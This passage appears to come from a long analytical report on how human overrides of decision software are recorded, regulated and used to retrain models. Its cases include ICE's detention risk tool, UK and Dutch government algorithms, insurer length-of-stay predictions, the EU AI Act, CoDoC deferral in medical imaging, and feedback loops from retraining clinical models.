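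The evidence is better for the change of 5 June 2017, when the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Because the change was sudden, a gradual shift in arrests cannot easily explain the drop. But ICE altered the flight scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the new scores from those of the new recommendations.

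Officers' overrides may also have contributed to this change. After Reuters revealed it in 2018, DHS said it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, think overrides helped drive the change. In New York, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low public safety rating in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The timing fits, but nothing like the 2014 memo connects the overrides to the change. The administration had told officers in February to treat all immigration violations alike, and that instruction could have produced both the overrides and the new version of the tool.

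The override rate dropped as soon as the new version arrived because the tool no longer made the recommendation that officers had been rejecting. Meanwhile, ICE in New York released fewer than 5% of the people rated low for both flight risk and danger, compared with 50% to 70% before February 2015. In 2018, ICE said the tool could still advise on bond, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. In New York that year, ICE set bond for one of the 3,288 people whose detention was discretionary.

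A lawsuit accused the New York office of refusing release as a matter of policy. According to The Intercept (2020), the plaintiffs argued that the share of people released should have risen after 2017 because ICE was arresting more people who qualified. This is an allegation, but it is consistent with the New York data.

### A British visa tool and a Dutch benefits model

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it considered higher risk. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. Two campaigning organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, brought a legal challenge. They argued that past refusals helped to decide which nationalities stayed on the list, so red ratings led to more refusals, which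 were then used to justify further red ratings.

The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020 and promised a redesign, but it did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The government's borders inspector had warned in 2017 that the colour rating could become the decision in practice, but a warning is weaker evidence than a finding that this had happened. The claim of a feedback loop is plausible but unproven, because no one published the analysis that would settle it, a comparison of applications that differed only in their colour rating.

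The Dutch tax administration used a model to pick out childcare benefit claims for manual checks. Its developers had trained it on earlier claims that officials had labelled correct or incorrect. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

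That finding concerns one of the model's inputs, but the officials' labels may also have misled it. Dutch officials applied the benefit rules very harshly at the time and could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small error. If a missing signature was enough to make a claim "incorrect", a model trained on such labels would learn to flag families who struggle with forms, and officials would then check more of those families and find more errors. This is an inference from how the system worked, and it explains only part of the scandal. The authorities wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents under repayment rules that people wrote and enforced.

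Both systems could have gone wrong without any overrides. In the Dutch case, the training labels were officials' ordinary decisions, most of which probably involved no disagreement with software. A log limited to overrides would have missed the problem. An agency that wants to learn from its officials has to ask what every decision in the training data represents, including the routine ones.

### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

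The Home Office has another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for enforcement action. In 2024, the Guardian reported on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained after a long freedom of information dispute. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The Home Office responded that the tool follows fixed rules to organise work, and that a person reviews every recommendation.

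Both statements can be true, and the arrangement would still distort the record. Suppose officials privately disagree with 100 out of 1,000 recommendations. If rejecting one takes ten minutes and accepting it takes two seconds, they may reject only the 40 that trouble them most. The log then contains 960 acceptances, 60 of which are unrecorded disagreements. Anyone who retrains the tool on that log will count those 60 as support for its advice. The unrecorded disagreements will also tend to come from the busiest offices and to involve moderate errors, which developers are least likely to notice by other means.

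It is reasonable to ask officials to explain their overrides, because this deters arbitrary decisions and because overrides without reasons are hard to learn from, as in the hospital logs. An agency could keep those benefits and remove most of the bias by also asking for an equally short explanation for a random sample of acceptances.

Pressure can also come from a performance target. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer (private plans within the American public scheme for older people), owned naviHealth. NaviHealth's software predicted how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline.

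UnitedHealth said that it did not use the software to decide coverage. It said the prediction was a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients' families sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue without ruling on whether the claims are true. The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure does not give the error rate for all denials, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

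If staff did work to such a target, the insurer's records would be nearly useless for checking the predictions. A patient with a predicted stay of 17 days would tend to leave on about the 17th day because the insurer stopped paying, and the record would make the prediction look accurate. Retraining a model on such records would reinforce the 17-day prediction, even if many of those patients needed 25 days. To check the predictions, the insurer would need data on outcomes other than length of stay, such as falls at home or returns to hospital.

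At ICE, the pressure came from superiors. Hausman reports that before June 2017, officers overrode recommendations of release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations of detention. After the change, officers disagreed with the tool in favor of release slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them, and officers who have been overruled a few times may stop trying to release people.

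Later checks added to the pressure on officers to detain people. In the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended for detention. The inspector general examined 266 of those releases and judged the written justification insufficient in 190 (71%), according to HSToday's summary of the June 2024 report. The criticism was fair under ICE's rules, but the sample contained only releases, so an officer who reads about it will conclude that detaining someone is safer for their career. The same review found that ICE had disbanded the office overseeing the tool in January 2017 without reassigning its duties. The tool lost the ability to recommend release five months later.

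### Is a new score a new regulation?

In the United States, an agency that makes a binding rule must usually publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Some legal scholars argue that a change to a government tool can be such a rule. Danielle Citron argued more generally in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers who turn policy into code can change the policy, and that the public has no chance to object.

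The argument applies especially to overrides. An officer who detains a low-risk person against the tool's advice decides one case, and that person can ask an immigration judge to review the decision. When the agency changes the scores to match thousands of such decisions, it sets policy for people no officer has yet met. Such a rule should be made by someone with the authority to do so, for published reasons, and with a way to contest it. ICE's changes met at most the first of these requirements. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to publish the tool's scoring method, in *Manipulating Risk*, about eight years after the pilot. Until then, a person rated a high flight risk could not have known that their date of entry had decided the rating.

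ICE can answer that the tool only recommends and that a supervisor still decides every case. Agencies may generally issue non-binding guidance without a formal procedure. But this defense depends on how supervisors behave, and Hausman's results count against it. If officials almost never depart from a recommendation to detain, and releases halve when the tool can no longer recommend release, the recommendation works much like a binding rule. American courts have sometimes considered whether an agency treats a document as binding, whatever its label. Hausman concludes more modestly that an agency should make such policy changes as openly as any others.

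A more serious, practical objection is that developers change software constantly, while a formal rulemaking can take a year or more. ICE used 19 versions of its tool between 2012 and 2016. If each had needed public comment, the agency would have left known faults in place for months, harming the people it was scoring. In August 2020, the Home Office was able to withdraw its visa tool within days, but a slow procedure for every change might have delayed the withdrawal.

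But most of those 19 versions changed little or nothing. Koulish and Calvo found only two substantial shifts after the launch, in January 2014 and February 2015. Giving public notice of two changes in four years is feasible, and a published list with a sentence on each of the other versions would have been enough.

It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. An agency could run each proposed version on past cases and count how many recommendations change, in which direction and for whom. That would have exposed the drug possession change at once. But the count is not enough, because a repair can also have a large effect. When the Boston hospitals stopped an alert from misreading the word "hemolyzed" as a low potassium result, they halved the number of alerts, but they were only applying the existing medical policy more accurately. Giving 14 points to a recent arrival changes the rule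 itself, and would even if it affected only a few people.

*Manipulating Risk* proposes two further safeguards. The agency should re-evaluate the tool's logic against outcomes, and immigration judges, advocates and the people in detention should be able to challenge the tool's assessments. Such challenges would also improve the data, because a detained person who can see the score can point out that the address is wrong or the conviction belongs to someone else. The tool and a hurried officer may both lack that information.

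### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in migration control, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to stop the system, and to decide in any particular situation not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

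A rule that punished staff for departing from a prediction would be hard to reconcile with those provisions, since an employee who fears discipline is not free in practice to override it. It is less clear how the provisions apply to a form that requires reasons only when an official overrides. The official can still override, and Article 14 does not say that agreeing and disagreeing must take the same effort. It also does not require anyone to compare overrides with outcomes.

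Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after it enters use, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The alleged fault in the British visa tool closely resembles such a loop. The rule would apply more clearly to a model that updates itself than to one that staff retrain once a year, because the article does not specify whether occasional retraining counts as continuing to learn.

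The Act also partly addresses the problem of frequent changes. A high-risk system normally needs a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, however, the provider can describe certain changes in advance and have the first assessment cover them. An agency could use this to set limits, for example by allowing automatic adjustments to the weights but not the removal of a recommendation.

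The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A points system like ICE's, with scores that officials set by hand, might therefore fall outside the Act even if thousands of overrides had shaped those scores. The Act originally applied its duties to uses such as migration and benefits from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for those uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether Articles 14 and 15 already bind a given agency depends on that amendment.

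Article 86 may prove more useful than either to the person affected. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role. The right covers only the individual decision, so the organisation doesn't have to explain why it previously changed the system.

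### US federal instructions to agencies

American federal agencies work under a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's version in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

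For such systems, an agency must test the software before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it. It must provide suitable human oversight, including a way to intervene. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. The memorandum also directs agencies to seek feedback from users and the public.

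Much depends on the words "principal basis", because an agency can argue that a supervisor's judgement is the principal basis for detention and the score only one input. Override records would help to test that argument. It has merit if supervisors depart from the score in both directions and for reasons that vary with the case, but if they follow nearly every recommendation to detain, it is difficult to identify another basis for the decision.

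Appeals also produce evidence that internal overrides lack, because the reviewer does not answer to the manager who set the target. But people appeal only if they know they can and have the means. An agency that learned only from successful appeals would repeat the selection problem in the insurer's case by correcting its tool mainly for people with lawyers.

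## Learning from past disagreements when to hand a case to a person

An organisation can use past disagreements to work out which cases a person should decide, instead of changing its tool as ICE did. This produces an escalation rule learned from data rather than set by a committee. To learn the rule, developers need past cases that each contain a model output, a human decision and a confirmed outcome.

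### The hand-over condition

A case should go to a person when

person's expected error + cost of the person's time < model's expected error.

All three terms must be in the same unit. If a hospital would do up to 50 reviews to prevent one wrong decision, each review counts as 0.02 errors. If a dangerous discharge does more harm than a needless admission, the discharge counts as more than one error.

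In an invented example, a model and a clinician separately decide whether to admit each of 1,000 emergency patients, 800 with full medical records and 200 with sparse ones. The example assumes, unrealistically, that the hospital later learns the right decision for each patient.

| Group | Model wrong | Clinician wrong | They disagreed and the clinician was right | They disagreed and the model was right |
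|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records (800) | 32 (4%) | 48 (6%) | 12 | 28 |
| Sparse records (200) | 30 (15%) | 16 (8%) | 22 | 8 |
| All (1,000) | 62 | 64 | 34 | 36 |

Who should decide depends on how complete the patient's record is, even though total errors are similar whether the model or the clinician decides every case. For patients with sparse records, the clinician's 8% error rate plus 2% for time is less than the model's 15% error rate, so the clinician should decide. For patients with full records, the clinician's 6% plus 2% is more than the model's 4%, so the model should decide. Splitting the work this way leads to 48 errors, 14 fewer than using the model alone. Preventing those 14 errors takes 200 clinician reviews, or about 14 reviews per error.

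Only the disagreements affect the error count. When the model and the clinician agree, handing the case over takes time and changes nothing.

The rule for handing over cases needs an estimate of the clinician's accuracy as well as the model's uncertainty, because handing over every uncertain case wastes time if the clinician finds the same cases just as hard. The clinicians must also have made the recorded decisions without seeing the model's output, because automation bias would otherwise hide some of the disagreements. The rule assumes an average clinician, but the one on duty may be better or worse, so a later proposal weights overrides by skill.

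### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, applied this idea to medical images. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. Their system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), dates from a time when medical AI usually meant a program that did one task and gave each image one score. Hospitals often could not alter such a program for regulatory or commercial reasons, so CoDoC uses only the score:

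1. Developers choose a threshold for the diagnostic model. A score above it counts as a positive result.
2. They collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's reading and a confirmed result, such as a biopsy.
3. They divide the cases into four groups according to the clinician's reading and the true result, and estimate how common each score is in each group.
4. They smooth these estimates. A hospital may have only a few dozen confirmed cancers, and chance gaps between their scores would otherwise determine which cases go to a clinician.
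5. They decide how much a missed disease matters relative to a false alarm. They can then calculate, for each score, whether the clinician or the model is likely to do better. They can also add a penalty for each hand-over to represent the clinician's time.
6. When a new image arrives, the clinician reads it if its score falls in a range where clinicians do better. Otherwise, the model's result stands.

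An earlier method searched for the cut-off scores that worked best on past cases, without CoDoC's smoothing. With plenty of data, the two methods gave nearly identical results, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

The largest mammography test used records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months of the scan. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement. In the table, sensitivity is the share of those cancers that each arrangement detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

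| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as the two readers and cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. False alarms fell by about a fifth according to these figures, although the paper's abstract gives 25%.

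The evidence is weaker for Dvijotham and colleagues' further claim that CoDoC could outperform double reading with only 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, its specificity was slightly higher than the two readers' (96.5%), but it detected fewer cancers (64.4%), so a screening service would miss more cancers in order to save time.

The results from a New York hospital look even better. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the number of readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, and a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. If a radiologist missed a cancer, the woman would probably not have had a biopsy that soon, so the data would list her as healthy. This is another case of selective labels. It makes the radiologists look more accurate than they were, so a rule learned from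 these data may send them too many cases.

The tuberculosis data avoid that problem because all 23,954 people had a sputum test, whatever their X-ray looked like. They attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems read their chest X-rays. CoDoC improved the specificity of three of the AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and needed a radiologist for about a quarter to a third of cases.

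It did not improve the other two systems, which were the most accurate. To find out whether any rule could have, the researchers fitted one to the test cases themselves and let it hand over cases in up to ten separate score ranges. Even with that advantage, the rule barely helped. No rule based only on those two systems' scores would have been worth using, though one that also considered other information, such as the patient's symptoms, might have been.

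All these results come from simulations on old records. The clinicians had read the images in their ordinary work or for an earlier study. They might read differently if they knew the software had passed them only the difficult cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when it announced the final paper.

There appears to be no published prospective trial of CoDoC. The closest later study, *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, compared a tuberculosis model with ten experienced radiologists in a population with high rates of HIV. At a balanced threshold, the model was no worse than the radiologists on sensitivity or specificity. But the model's output did not affect patients' care, and the study did not test a rule for when to hand a case to a person.

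### Testing whether doctors know something extra

A doctor can be less accurate than a model overall and still know something useful that the model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend assessing such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which assigns points for findings such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home.

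The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only 42% of all the patients needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital after being sent home. If admission was correct only for those patients, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with almost the same sensitivity (98%, compared with 99% for the doctors). Based on these figures, a hospital might decide to follow the score and ignore the doctors.

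The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score. An algorithm that uses only those facts must treat both patients in a pair alike. If the doctors knew nothing more, swapping their decisions within a pair would be as likely to remove an error as to add one. Of 1,000 pairs, a swap would have changed the number of errors in only 44, because in the rest the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed admission and discharged the one who didn't.

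The doctors therefore had useful information beyond the nine facts, even though they admitted far too many people. For instance, a patient may have told them about taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A hospital could run the same test on an override log, since patients with identical inputs get identical recommendations, and any difference between the decisions must come from an override.

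The test has several weaknesses. Admission can affect the outcome, since a patient on a ward is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home. In these hospitals, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor decided on the procedure, and the researchers counted readmissions among discharged patients, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The extra information may also be in the chart, in which case the hospital could add it to the model instead of consulting a doctor. And the test cannot show which patients would benefit from a doctor's opinion. In a later analysis of 2,893 of these patients, grouping those who matched on all nine facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

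Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced identical patients with patients who "look the same" to a whole class of models. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the class,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α,

where *X* is what the models can see, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. Within such a group, the models' predictions have almost no linear relationship with what happens to the patients. If the doctors' decisions still predict the outcome there, they add something that none of those models can.

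In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the bleeding patients. Using simple decision trees, they reduced more than 5,000 patient profiles to seven groups and found that the doctors' decisions added information to the trees' predictions. With so few groups, a hospital can estimate for each one whether to consult a doctor or rely on the score. But the result depends on the type of model used. A more complex model might find differences that simple trees miss, which would show that some of the doctors' apparent knowledge was already in the data.

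### Using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes

Those tests need outcomes, which child-protection hotlines lack for the calls that workers screen out. If workers screen out every call of a certain kind, the usual statistical corrections for selective labels fail, because they need at least a few observed outcomes for each kind of call. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest using the workers' decisions in place of the missing outcomes when the workers agree.

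Usually only one worker handles each call, so the researchers have to infer whether workers would agree. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions and keep the cases where one decision has a very high predicted probability. If the model gives a 95% probability of an investigation and such predictions come true 95% of the time, workers almost always investigate that kind of call. When neither decision has a high predicted probability, workers may still agree, because the model may be poor at predicting what they do.

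A single worker could create a false impression of agreement, for example by taking most of the night calls. To check for this, the researchers calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted for slightly more. They exclude cases in which one person or a few people have a large influence on the prediction. They then train the final model on the workers' decisions in the remaining cases and on recorded outcomes in all others.

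This also helps when the recorded outcome is too narrow. The hotline's existing model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but a family may need a visit even if removal is unlikely. The researchers found that their method improved precision for high-risk cases that the removal data did not capture. A hotline could instead keep the two sources separate, with people deciding the cases on which workers agree and the model specialising in the rest.

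The method assumes that workers who agree are right, but they might share a prejudice against poor families or be following the same instruction, as the US probation officers did in sex offence cases. Checking that no single worker dominates does not detect a bias that all the workers share. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred decisions across demographic groups, but acknowledge that this cannot settle whether the workers are right. An agency could learn more by investigating a small random sample of the calls that its workers agree to screen out.

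### Asking for an adjustment instead of a full forecast

If a person does know something extra, the question the software shows them affects how useful their answer is. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking people for their own forecast with asking them how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have.

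Suppose a model uses a patient's chart to predict a five-day hospital stay, and a nurse knows that the patient has nobody at home. To forecast the full stay, the nurse must both interpret the chart and judge the effect of living alone. If the nurse's errors are independent and typically two days for the first step and one day for the second, the full forecast is typically off by about 2.2 days (the square root of 2² + 1²). If the nurse leaves the chart to the model and estimates only how many days to add, the nurse's error is about one day.

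The researchers proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The benefit is greater when people are inconsistent in using the information the algorithm already has, and smaller when they are inconsistent in judging their private information. For a perfectly consistent person, the two questions work equally well. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results, but clinicians may find it harder to know what a complicated model has already taken into account.

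People may not make this separation unless someone asks them to. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not they know anything extra. If so, they change the recommendation too much when they have nothing to add and too little when they know something important. A log of modified recommendations would then include many changes based on no new information. An override form could reduce this problem by asking what the clinician knows that isn't in the chart and how much it should change the recommendation.

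### Designing advice around people's mistakes

Another option is to change the advice to suit the people who receive it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people performed best in only 16 of them. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the most accurate advice is not always the most helpful, because its value depends on which decisions it changes.

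They tested this in an online hiring game in which 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. The participants saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm received only the applicant's personality type, A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

The "predictive" algorithm gave the advice that would have been most accurate if everyone had followed it. It recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good, including all the engineers. The "complementary" algorithm ignored the engineers, because people would hire them anyway. Most type E applicants for the other jobs were bad, so it recommended rejecting the whole type.

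Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. An algorithm acting alone could have reached about 76%. Participants overrode the complementary algorithm in 25.6% of cases and the predictive one in 19.7%, so an organisation that kept the algorithm with fewer overrides would have kept the one that led to worse decisions.

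Designers who have data only on decisions made without advice can apply the same idea by training a model on the mistakes people make. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this works if people are more likely to follow advice where their own judgement is poor. A hospital might then advise doctors only on the kinds of cases they tend to get wrong.

That assumption is risky in medicine. The complementary algorithm gave wrong advice about every type E engineer and relied on participants to override it. They could because they knew exactly how the algorithm worked and that every engineer was good. Clinicians rarely have that certainty, and in the vignette study described earlier, they accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A clinical system would be safer if it gave no advice in cases where doctors already do well. In the hiring game, participants made 78.8% of decisions correctly with a version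 that gave no advice on two of the five personality types, which was still better than with the predictive algorithm.

### Predicting which answers users will reject

CoDoC relies on a diagnostic score and a confirmed result, but a language model that answers questions about a patient's chart often has neither. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, tried using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. They studied a language model built into the health records of an academic medical centre and predicted, before the model answered, whether the user would reject the answer.

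The system logged 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, but users rated only 1.6% of them. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, the researchers had 878 rated queries. They trained a simple statistical model on the text of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. They tested it on 19 weeks of new queries, retraining it each week. It scored 0.719 (0.5 is chance), about 16% higher than a version that used only the question.

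The researchers propose that the system could abstain from answering when a rejection is very likely, or trigger safeguards, such as a warning or an automatic fact check, when a rejection is merely possible. These two uses need different thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged queries whose answers users rejected, and recall is the share of rejected answers that the model flagged. Users rejected 168 of the 427 answers in the test.

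| Setting | Queries flagged | Flagged and rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 25 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Intermediate | 263 | 138 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Triggering safeguards | 415 | 167 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

At the abstaining setting, the system would have withheld only three answers that users liked, but it would still have given 146 of the 168 that they rejected. The model reached a recall of 0.99, but it flagged 97% of all queries to do so. Flagging every query would have given a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.39. A hospital that wants to miss almost no rejections could skip the prediction and run the safeguards on every answer.

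Predicting that a person will reject an answer is different from predicting that the answer is wrong. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information and another of missing details about a pacemaker and earlier treatment. The nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary, or they may have accepted answers with the same faults. Nobody checked the answers against the charts, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

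If the medical centre treated these predictions as a measure of error, it might withhold answers from the physicians who check them most carefully and give nurse practitioners answers without extra checks. Applying the hand-over condition requires knowing how likely the answer is to be wrong and how likely the clinician is to do worse without it, and a thumbs-down measures neither. The centre could estimate the chance of error by having experts check a random sample of answers, including ones that users liked or never rated.

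## Retraining a model on records its own advice has changed

Patients and treatments change over the years, so a hospital may retrain its model on newer records. If clinicians have been following the model's advice, those records include outcomes that the advice helped cause. The model's warnings can look exaggerated if acting on them prevented many emergencies, while its predictions of death can look correct even when its advice led to the deaths. Most estimates of the damage come from simulations, but simple arithmetic can show how it happens.

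### How a successful alert removes itself

In an invented example, a model alerts clinicians when a patient's risk of deteriorating is at least 20%. Of 200 patients with one warning sign, 60 (30%) would deteriorate without treatment. The model alerts for all 200, clinicians treat them all, and treatment halves the risk, so only 30 deteriorate. The records now show a risk of 15%. After retraining on those records, the model stops alerting for patients with the sign, clinicians stop treating them, and 60 of the next 200 deteriorate.

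The 15% figure is correct for patients whose clinicians receive an alert. When the hospital installs the new version, it removes the alert and makes the figure wrong. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* treats this as a general problem. If a score already guides treatment, it affects the outcome, so replacing it leaves the new score miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match the rates that follow.

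Running the new version silently alongside the old one would not reveal the fault. With the old version still sending alerts, 15% of patients with the sign would deteriorate, so the new version's estimate would look correct until it went live.

Keeping the older records only delays the problem. If the hospital starts with records of 200 untreated patients and adds each treated group of 200, the recorded risk falls to 22.5%, then 20%, then 18.75%, when the alert disappears. If the hospital uses only the latest records, the alert may come and go, because the 60 deteriorations restore it at the next retraining and treatment then removes it again.

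### What overrides reveal, and when they mislead

Suppose clinicians override 50 of the 200 alerts and leave those patients untreated. If the 50 are typical, 15 of them deteriorate, along with 22 or 23 of the 150 treated patients. The recorded risk for the whole group is 18.75%, still below the 20% threshold. Clinicians would have to leave at least 67 patients untreated to keep it from falling below the threshold.

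Those 50 patients are the hospital's only evidence of what happens without treatment. A developer who looked at them separately would find the true rate of 30%, but the group is so small that the developer could only narrow the rate to between about 19% and 44%. The log must also record what the clinician did, because many prescribers in the primary care study planned to follow part of the advice they overrode.

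But clinicians rarely override at random. Suppose they leave lower-risk patients untreated, and only 5 of the 50 (10%) deteriorate. Of the other 150, 55 would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment cuts this to 27 or 28 (18%). The developer sees a lower risk in untreated patients than in treated ones, and might conclude that the sign is harmless and the treatment dangerous. Overrides become a more misleading measure of untreated risk as clinicians get better at choosing whom to leave untreated.

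### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues called this kind of prediction "performative", because acting on it changes the data that later versions learn from. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on the subject and give the standard definition of a model's performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the model's error on a case *z*, and *D*(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once people use that model. Ordinary training assumes *D* stays the same whatever the model predicts. In the example, the risk in *D* was 30% without an alert and 15% with one.

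Patients can do badly even when a model's performative risk is low, because a model can also be accurate by causing what it predicts. In simulations for *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), accuracy rose sharply when the model could account for the effect of its own prediction. But a model that only maximises accuracy may lead to too much treatment or too little.

The warning-sign alert is "self-negating" because its prediction prompts treatment that prevents the outcome. A "self-fulfilling" prediction makes the outcome more likely. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung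 failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After a few years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved by then, but the records cannot show it because nobody in this group receives the treatment.

Doctors created the same loop long before they had software. If they expect a patient in a coma not to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the death then seems to confirm the prognosis. According to Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication*, clinicians regard this as unavoidable, because the alternative is to keep some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

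### A rising false positive rate that the usual score misses

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop with a model that predicted death, using records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

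The false positive rate is the share of survivors who the model predicted would die. It started at 20%, and when clinicians always trusted the model, it kept rising with each update. The researchers reset the model's cut-off every time to bring the rate back to 20%, but this failed because the mistakes didn't show up in the altered records.

A simplified version shows why. Of 900 patients who would survive with treatment, the model wrongly flags 180 (20%), and all 180 die after clinicians withhold treatment. The records contain 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so its false positive rate appears to be zero. To restore the intended 20%, developers lower the cut-off until the model flags 144 of the 720. Among the next 900 such patients, it will wrongly flag 324, or 36%. One more round brings the rate to 49%. The simulation set the cut-off using the original, unaltered records as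 well, which should slow the rise.

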